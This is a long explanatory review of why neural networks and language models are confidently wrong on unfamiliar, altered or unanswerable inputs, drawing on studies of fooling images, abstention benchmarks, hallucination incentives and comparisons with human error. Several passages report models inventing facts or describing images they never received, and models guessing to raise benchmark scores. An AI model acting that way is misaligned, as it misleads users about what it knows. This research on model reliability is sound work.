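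In a likely example, Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). When they added speckled noise to the faces, the network's estimates went up. They suspect it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This would work well on clean photographs, so ordinary test results would not reveal the problem.

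A shortcut can make a network confident as well as wrong. If a feature nearly always came with one label in training, the network can reduce its penalty by giving that feature a large weight. That label then gets a large lead wherever the feature appears, even if nothing else in the picture fits.

In an early demonstration, described in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random images, changed them at random, and kept each change that raised a network's confidence in some category. Within 50 rounds, a digit classifier labeled images that looked nothing like digits as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

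They also tested AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 categories. Images resembling television static mostly failed to fool it. The network's median confidence in these images was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although it reached 99% for 45 categories. A second method, which favored regular patterns, produced a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these *fooling images* contained a recognizable fragment of the category, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Removing some of the repeated fragments often lowered the network's confidence slightly, which suggests that it was adding up local features and making little use of overall shape.

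Adding a "none of these" category seems to protect a network mainly against the kinds of nonsense included in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers with the fooling images labeled as a separate category. The new networks recognized those images, but the same search soon found others that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

Fooling images show how confident a network can be about a meaningless input. They provide little evidence of how often this happens by accident, because researchers found them by searching specifically for confident errors.

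### When confidence falls

Kang and colleagues questioned the common belief that networks become erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on eight sets of images or text and tested them on altered or unusual versions, such as blurred faces and sketches of objects the networks had learned from photographs. On average, the networks' predictions came closer to one constant answer as the new inputs became easier for a simple model to tell from the training data.

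This constant was roughly the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that means assigning each category a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common categories, each gets 10%, which is the least confident answer possible.

Kang and colleagues traced this drift through the layers. In a trained network, the weights respond mainly to a limited set of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from one layer to the next. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. On their own, the biases produced something close to the average answer.

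The drift is useful only if the average answer is cautious. In one experiment, a network learned to predict rewards: 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten categories, random guessing scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so declining is the best answer when the picture gives no information. This network declined more often as the pictures became noisier. A standard classifier, whose training had not rewarded declining, almost never did.

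This doesn't contradict the theorem about ReLU networks, because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit. In the mathematical part of their work, Kang and colleagues keep the input within a fixed size and examine whether it matches the learned patterns.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) suggests that predictions become extreme mainly in networks whose output has no upper or lower limit and that lack *normalization layers*, which keep signals within a standard range. The paper notes that a softmax output can't grow without limit, but the logits used to compute it can, and the confidence then approaches 100%. Normalization doesn't fully explain the cautious behavior, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in networks without it.

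Taken together, the results suggest roughly this pattern for classifiers:

| Unfamiliar input | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|
| Numbers far beyond the training range, in a ReLU network without normalization | Rises toward 100% |
| Familiar objects with heavy blur, noise or a new style | Tends to fall toward the average answer |
| New objects that share features with a known category | Often stays high |
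| Inputs that someone has optimized to fool the network | Can reach nearly 100% |

The second row has exceptions. With the speckled faces, the age estimates moved away from the average and the signal inside the network grew. Kang and colleagues also measured averages over whole sets of pictures, which can hide individual errors like the fire truck that Inception-v3 confidently labeled "fireboat".

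A network can also become less confident and still be overconfident, like the doctors on hard cases, if its accuracy falls more than its confidence. *Exactness at Inference* points out that when a network predicts a quantity, people may be less suspicious of a plausible, middling number than of an absurd one.

### What larger models and broader data have changed

Researchers used to test image classifiers by adding blur, noise or compression to photographs. The hundreds of millions of web pictures used to train some newer models include many examples of all three. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) therefore uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. One large model classified 99.8% of normal pictures correctly, but 88% when a checkerboard of light and dark squares was laid over them, 45% when they were rebuilt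 as mosaics and 25% when they were covered with stickers. Even so, the best of the 58 vision models tested matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on such tests.

Most of this progress seems to come from the variety of the training data. *Effective robustness* is how much better a model does on unusual pictures than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that adding more data of the same kind did not improve the effective robustness of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings disappeared when the models were trained only on natural photographs.

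Model size also helps, but less. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models cope better with gradual changes such as snow or a cartoon style, partly because they are more accurate to begin with. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the gains from more data level off against deliberately misleading changes, and that careful selection of the data matters more than its quantity. Broad training has made many formerly unfamiliar pictures familiar, but it is less clear that it has changed how models handle those that are still unfamiliar.

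Unlike the cat-dog classifier, a vision-language model can answer "this is neither a cat nor a dog", because its final softmax gives probabilities for the next piece of text instead of for the two labels. How likely the model is to give such an answer depends on its training.

As with the four-eared rabbit, neural networks often give the usual answer when a familiar object has one altered detail. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93% of counting questions correctly on original pictures and 15% on altered ones. On the altered pictures, 85% of its answers gave the usual count. The effect depends on the subject of the picture, though. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85%) than on the originals (73%).

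A model may encode a detail that its answer leaves out. The models Vo and colleagues tested rarely counted an animal's extra leg, but a simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision components got 95% of the leg counts right. The error therefore probably arises later, when the model combines what the picture shows with what it learned from text. Removing the background from the altered pictures more than doubled average accuracy, to 38%, presumably because less in the picture suggested the usual answer. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and in two open model families they gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones.

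Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% in Vo and colleagues' tests, but accuracy fell when the models reasoned for even longer. The newer models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, mostly had reasoning switched off, so their scores may understate what they can do.

These errors are a form of shortcut learning in which the model relies on the question instead of the picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading associations found in real images and reported that even the best models often relied on them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation: if the question nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the picture can do almost as well in training as one that uses it.

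Suppose the correct answer to "how many legs does this dog have?" is "four" in 999 of 1,000 training examples. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "four" a probability of 99.9% has an average penalty of about 0.008, compared with zero for a perfect model. It is also perfectly calibrated on the training data. When it is shown a dog with five legs, it still gives the wrong answer, "four", a probability of 99.9%. More examples in the same proportions would barely change this, because the penalty for ignoring the picture would stay small. A larger share of pictures of unusual dogs would raise that penalty.

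Real training questions vary widely in how much they depend on the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that the picture raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas. At least one of five commercial models could answer 46% of the questions correctly without the picture.

There is less evidence on how sure these models are than on how often they are right. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) describes their overconfidence as systematic. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted 1,000 answers by hand and found that most of the confident errors came from visual details the model had misread or invented.

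The clearest case is when a model answers questions about an image it never received, as can happen when an upload fails. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested this with models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Newer models are better at ordinary vision tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89% across five of them in November 2026, according to Roboflow's *Vision Evals*. But scores on questions with images don't measure whether a model would notice that an image is missing.

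## Language models on altered and unanswerable questions

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, so few subjects are entirely new to it. But a question can still be new in less obvious ways. It may match thousands of familiar questions except for one detail that changes the answer, such as a fifth leg in a picture of a dog. Or it may have no answer, which is probably unusual in training text because people who publish questions tend to publish the answers too.

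### Familiar questions with one decisive change

One question describes a lethargic patient who has no brain but has an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In a typical exam question, lethargy and an abnormal EEG might point to bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still answered that there could be a bleed. The right choice was to find out more about the patient's history first.

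*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions of this kind in the format of the US medical licensing exam. The questions are meant to trigger the Einstellung effect, which had kept strong chess players from seeing a shorter win. Some pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer. Others give a test result just past the normal cutoff for treatment and a reason the cutoff doesn't apply to this patient. Fifty-three of the questions include the option to seek more information.

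Five physicians averaged 66%. The leading language models in the study, which date from 2024 and January 2025, scored lower: DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50% and OpenAI's o1 48%. In one answer, o1 invented a cuff for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

Kim and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by asking it each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measuring how often its answers agreed. A model that picks the same option 14 times out of 15 is about 93% confident by this measure. All the leading models were overconfident because they often repeated the same wrong answer, and smaller models were mostly worse.

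The questions were designed to trap language models, so the scores don't show how often models would go wrong in ordinary practice, and five physicians are a small sample. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them missed and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 got 51% on those 20, almost the same as its overall score, so whatever made a question hard for physicians seems to have had little effect on the model's accuracy. It was reliably right on nine of the 20 and reliably wrong on eight.

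A simpler way to alter a question is to remove its right answer. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a clinical expert confirmed that the new option was the only correct choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer should find that it is missing, but one that picks the option that best fits a familiar pattern will probably choose wrongly.

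PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists six models in the study, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These are probably the extra errors caused by altering the questions. beSpacific's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports that performance sometimes fell by more than half, which would be impossible if the worst model still got 42 of 68 right. If so, the alterations lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and Llama's by about 38.

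Some of this drop may come from the new option itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had already found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a "none of the above" option seemed to confuse language models. The experiment therefore can't distinguish pattern matching from a tendency to avoid that kind of option.

### Questions with no answer

A dog's owner asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give. The vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six overlapping groups. Apart from the dog, the examples below are invented.

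| Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first joke ever told? |
| The question assumes something false | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who leads the league this week? |
| The answer depends on taste or values | Is the sea nicer than the mountains? |
| The facts given are incomplete | How much prednisone should the dog get? |
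| The request is unclear | How far is Springfield? |

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Abstaining included saying "I don't know", asking for a missing fact, or pointing out a false assumption. A second language model judged the replies, and its verdicts were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labeled, so small differences between models mean little.

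Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers but abstained on almost none of the questions in a medical set. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. They compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. When the experimenters deleted everything but the final question from a word problem, the reasoning models often made up the missing facts and used them to produce an answer.

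Letting these two models reason for longer made them more accurate, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed, so the finding may not apply to every reasoning model. The written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals.

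Tülu 3, a family of models, was released with a copy from each stage of training, and comparing the copies gives a clue to the cause. The early stages, which used example answers and preferences between answers, mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with incomplete facts. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made abstention worse.

### Why models guess

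In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called *hallucinations*. The paper explains why models start producing them and why later training doesn't get rid of them.

The first part concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues proved that this can produce false statements even if everything in the training text is true. Their proof connects writing true statements to recognizing them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

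error rate ≥ 2 × share of wrong labels − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small.

For a birthday that never appears in the training text, there are 364 possible errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that has learned only what birthdays look like gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The procedure therefore labels every date invalid, which is wrong only for the true date. The true date makes up half of the items labelled, so half of the labels are wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

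For a large set of arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those facts appear many times. The estimate builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species.

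Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. On those tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", just as on a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

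A penalty changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 3/4, or 75%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
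|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
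| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

The same problem can discourage developers from adopting a safety measure. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and withhold its answer if the two disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score rose from 43 to 52 when one point was deducted for each wrong answer. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

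### How much grading explains

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But developers use scores on public tests to choose among training methods and models, which could favor guessing over time. Training that rewards only correct answers can encourage guessing more directly, and the last stage of Tülu 3 is evidence of this.

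Training on human ratings may be another cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. This seems plausible, but the preference stage of Tülu 3's training mostly improved abstention, so human preferences don't always push a model toward guessing.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the grading account. They argue that a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, represents only statistical relations between pieces of text. It must always produce more text, and in their view it cannot detect when it lacks the facts. On this view, better incentives would change how a model words its answers but would not remove the cause of the errors. As evidence, they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured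 database and blocks any it can't confirm. In their tests, it prevented every false answer.

An outside check can work, but a model can also learn to decline, because "I don't know" is text that training can make more likely in the right places. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. GPT-5-mini's tendency to decline is also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the objection. A weaker form is more convincing. It holds that grading can't supply missing facts, and that it can make a model decline only when something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

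The grading account also explains guesses better than it explains mistaken certainty. If a model is 95% sure of the usual answer to an altered question, it should answer even when a wrong answer loses 9 points. On mARC-QA, the models often repeated the same wrong answer, which doesn't look like guessing. Penalties might still help in the long run if they led developers to include more trick questions in training and the models learned to be less sure of their answers to them.

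Kalai and colleagues' own experiment suggests that overconfidence is a separate problem. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how SimpleQA answers would be scored. With scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 75% likely to be right, but fewer than 75% of the models' answers were right. All four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also note that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be, so a model that responds well to stated penalties might still misjudge an ordinary request.

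### Signs that models register what they don't know

Kadavath and colleagues provided early evidence that a language model's confidence can be informative. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. A model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated on a broad collection of questions in this format.

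Further training on human feedback made the models' calibration much worse. But dividing the logits by 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme, largely repaired it on three tests. The training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence but left it informative. The tests used fairly conventional questions, so the same adjustment might not work on altered ones.

GPT-5-mini, a newer model, originally answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything, and its overall accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the previously declined questions right, so it had been declining mostly where it was likely to be wrong. However, most of the answers it originally gave were also wrong.

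The four larger models also responded to information about scoring, but not enough. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 3 points. These improvements suggest that the models could partly distinguish their likely errors from their other answers, since a model that couldn't would gain little by declining more selectively.

Research on the inside of models offers one explanation for these errors. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. A familiar name switches the circuit off. This can happen even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then invents an answer. It may therefore be less likely to invent answers about someone completely unknown to it than about someone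 who appeared once or twice in its training data.

Something similar may happen with unsolvable problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, but the models often failed to abstain when it wasn't. This is consistent with the doubt that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in models' written reasoning. Methods such as semantic entropy and training for calibration are meant to make such signs of doubt show in the answer.

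### Confident errors in late 2026

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many fields. The score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, with no penalty for declining to answer. Readers can therefore calculate how often a model was wrong from its score and its percentage of correct answers.

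The table combines figures for May 2026 from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* with later ones from Artificial Analysis. The last column shows what the same answers would have scored with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, May | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, May | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 | −12 |
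| Claude Opus 4.7, May | about 47% | about 20% | about 33% | 26 | about −13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, later | 68% or less | 14% or less | 18% or more | 54 | 26 or more |

At least 83% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were correct, compared with about 61% for GPT-5.5 in May. That minimum follows from Gemini's score and the fact that no model got more than 68% right. Models now make clearly fewer confident errors on ordinary factual questions, partly because they know more and partly because some decline to answer more often.

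Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model better at declining questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the *hallucination rate*. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by declining almost every question. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

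Grading has also begun to change. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main index of model quality and dropped MMLU-Pro, which gives no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues had called for this kind of change. Scores then improved, but the models changed in so many other ways that the new grading may have had little to do with it.

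These figures measure how often models answer wrongly, not their stated confidence. The evidence on stated confidence is older. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions on which no model scored above 30%. Those results are weak evidence about current models, which answer many more of the questions correctly.

Habitual answers to altered questions have been more persistent. *MedEinst* (2026) tested 15 language models and two *agents*, programs that use a model to carry out several steps, on medical cases altered to make the usual diagnosis wrong. Errors were common across the models. Some overlooked the decisive evidence, while others reasoned at length to justify the wrong diagnosis. The four-eared rabbits and similar pictures still misled newer vision-language models in 2026.

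In another medical study from 2026, models consistently narrowed the possible diagnoses to a single answer too soon, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026). Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that all 21 models in the study reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. They did much worse earlier on, when a doctor would list several possible diagnoses.

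It is harder to say how much models have improved on unanswerable questions, because AbstentionBench covered models only up to early 2025, and AA-Omniscience mostly tests whether a model declines when it lacks a fact, not whether it notices a false assumption or a missing weight. Models also still occasionally get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time.

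## Whether people and networks fail in the same way

The laboratory that diagnosed St. Louis encephalitis in New York and the classifier that labels an airplane "cat" both matched a new case to the most similar thing they had learned. Errors that look alike can have different causes, so a remedy that works on a network may not help a person.

### What they have in common

People and networks both judge a case by how well it fits patterns from earlier cases, and either can lack the right category altogether.

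A person's confidence can come from how consistent the information is, and a classifier's from how far one score exceeds the others. Neither person nor classifier bases confidence on how much experience it has with similar cases. This is probably the most important similarity between people and networks, because it explains why confidence often doesn't drop when a case is novel.

The likeness is loose, though. The same description would apply to almost anything that learns from examples, including a straight line fitted to ten data points, and it doesn't predict which cases people and networks will get wrong.

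### Where they differ

Stress, fatigue and rank affect people but not a classifier, which gives the same answer to the same picture at any time of day. The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to decide whether to fire, in the middle of a gunfight.

A person can also misreport a correct display, as a crew member apparently did with Flight 655's altitude. A standard classifier can't do this, because it computes its scores directly from pixel values, with no separate step of reading and reporting. Vision-language models are a partial exception, since their answers can leave out a detail that their vision components encoded, such as an animal's extra leg.

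Copies of one model tend to make the same error when given the same input. Suppose a new disease reaches 100 hospitals, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If the hospitals rely on doctors who err independently, about 30 hospitals will miss the disease and the others can alert them. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 70% chance that no hospital misses it and a 30% chance that every hospital does. The average number of misses is 30 in both cases, but if the model is wrong, there may be nobody to notice the mistake.

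Doctors don't err independently, because they share textbooks and training. In one study, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report an image of a gorilla in a set of lung CT scans. Copies of a language model can give different answers, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. The overlap in errors therefore needs to be measured for both doctors and models.

### Whether errors fall on the same cases

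If people and networks used the same method, they should get the same cases wrong, and not just the same number of cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with *error consistency*. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 68% of cases by luck alone, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Error consistency, written κ, corrects for this:

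κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If these two judges are both right or both wrong on 84% of cases, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

Ten people and several networks classified 1,280 pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, as if a cat had an elephant's skin. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The networks included CORnet-S, which is modeled on the primate visual system, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

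| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

Knowing which pictures one network got wrong would help a great deal in predicting the other network's errors, but very little in predicting a person's. CORnet-S's resemblance to a brain did not make its errors more useful for predicting a person's.

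*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 kinds of altered pictures. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most kinds, but they still tended to fail on different pictures than people did. More accurate models made more humanlike errors on five of the 17 kinds, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12, which included rotated and low-contrast pictures. On sketches, a few models trained on very large collections shared more errors with people than with standard networks.

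*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data, grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. When the distortions were mild, however, several models chose wrong labels that resembled people's wrong labels almost as closely as people's resembled each other's. Some distortions apparently create a "false lead" that draws people and networks to the same wrong answer.

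These were image models of a kind that predates today's chatbots. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks, and whether they struggled with the same items depended on the task. In a drawing game like Pictionary, people and ChatGPT-4 mostly had trouble with the same words, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). On trivia questions, people's accuracy had no clear relation to that of any of four chatbots, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.21. The chatbots resembled each other more, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.82 for five of the six pairs.

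Those figures are rough because they come from only 20 words and 22 questions. They may differ because a bad sketch is hard for anyone to interpret, whereas knowing trivia depends on what a judge has read.

The choice of test cases can also create a difference. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) revisits an experiment on recognizing small pieces of photographs. It reports that when experimenters trimmed or blurred a piece slightly past the point where most people could recognize it, the share of people who succeeded dropped by 71 percentage points, compared with only 14 points for computer vision programs. But the experimenters had chosen the pieces based on where people failed. When a machine selected the pieces, a network showed the larger drop and people the smaller one. The same caution applies to questions designed to trap language models,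 such as those in mARC-QA.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A hospital worried about relying on copies of one model could ask another company's model for a second opinion. How much this helps depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

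*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

This is a simplified version of a formula from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which also covers models with different error rates. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, two models with unrelated errors will both accept 1% of them, while two identical copies will both accept 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on fixed statements, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. In the example, those correlations would mean shared errors on 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims. Choosing a second model from another family also made little difference in their measurements, lowering shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and raising them from 8.4% to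 8.9% with another. A more accurate second model usually helps more than one from a different family.

Other tests show the same overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Correlated errors must account for much of the shortfall, because if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Weaker models may also have outvoted stronger ones.

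Shared training data is a likely cause of similar errors across networks. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures. Companies train language models on overlapping collections of text, which may make those models' errors similar too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A better model makes fewer errors, but a second good model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

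### Whether people can see what misled a network

People might make different errors from a network and still understand why the network went wrong. Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, using 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, which AlexNet confidently labeled as familiar objects. When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants still did better than chance.

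That last figure makes the agreement look stronger than it was. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that someone who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as better than chance. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and nobody matched the network on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives harder to rule out. The network had labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve something similar. Over ten such images, they picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had been more than 99% confident in its labels, with 999 alternatives available.

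The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People could often see the feature the network used, which is why they did better than chance when the alternatives were random. But they seem to have treated an orange curve as a weak clue that fits many objects, while it was enough for the network to pick a label. Both relied on how well a pattern fit, but people apparently needed much more of the pattern before choosing one answer.

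### Confidence before and after a task

Cash and colleagues also compared how well people and chatbots judged their own performance. In the drawing game, both groups estimated their scores out of 20 before the main round and again afterwards, without learning which answers were right.

| | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
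| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

After playing the game, people estimated their own scores slightly more accurately than before, while the chatbots' estimates became much less accurate. Gemini averaged less than one right answer but then estimated that it had got 14 right. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can judge how they did by how the task felt, such as whether an answer came easily, and that chatbots have no such experience.

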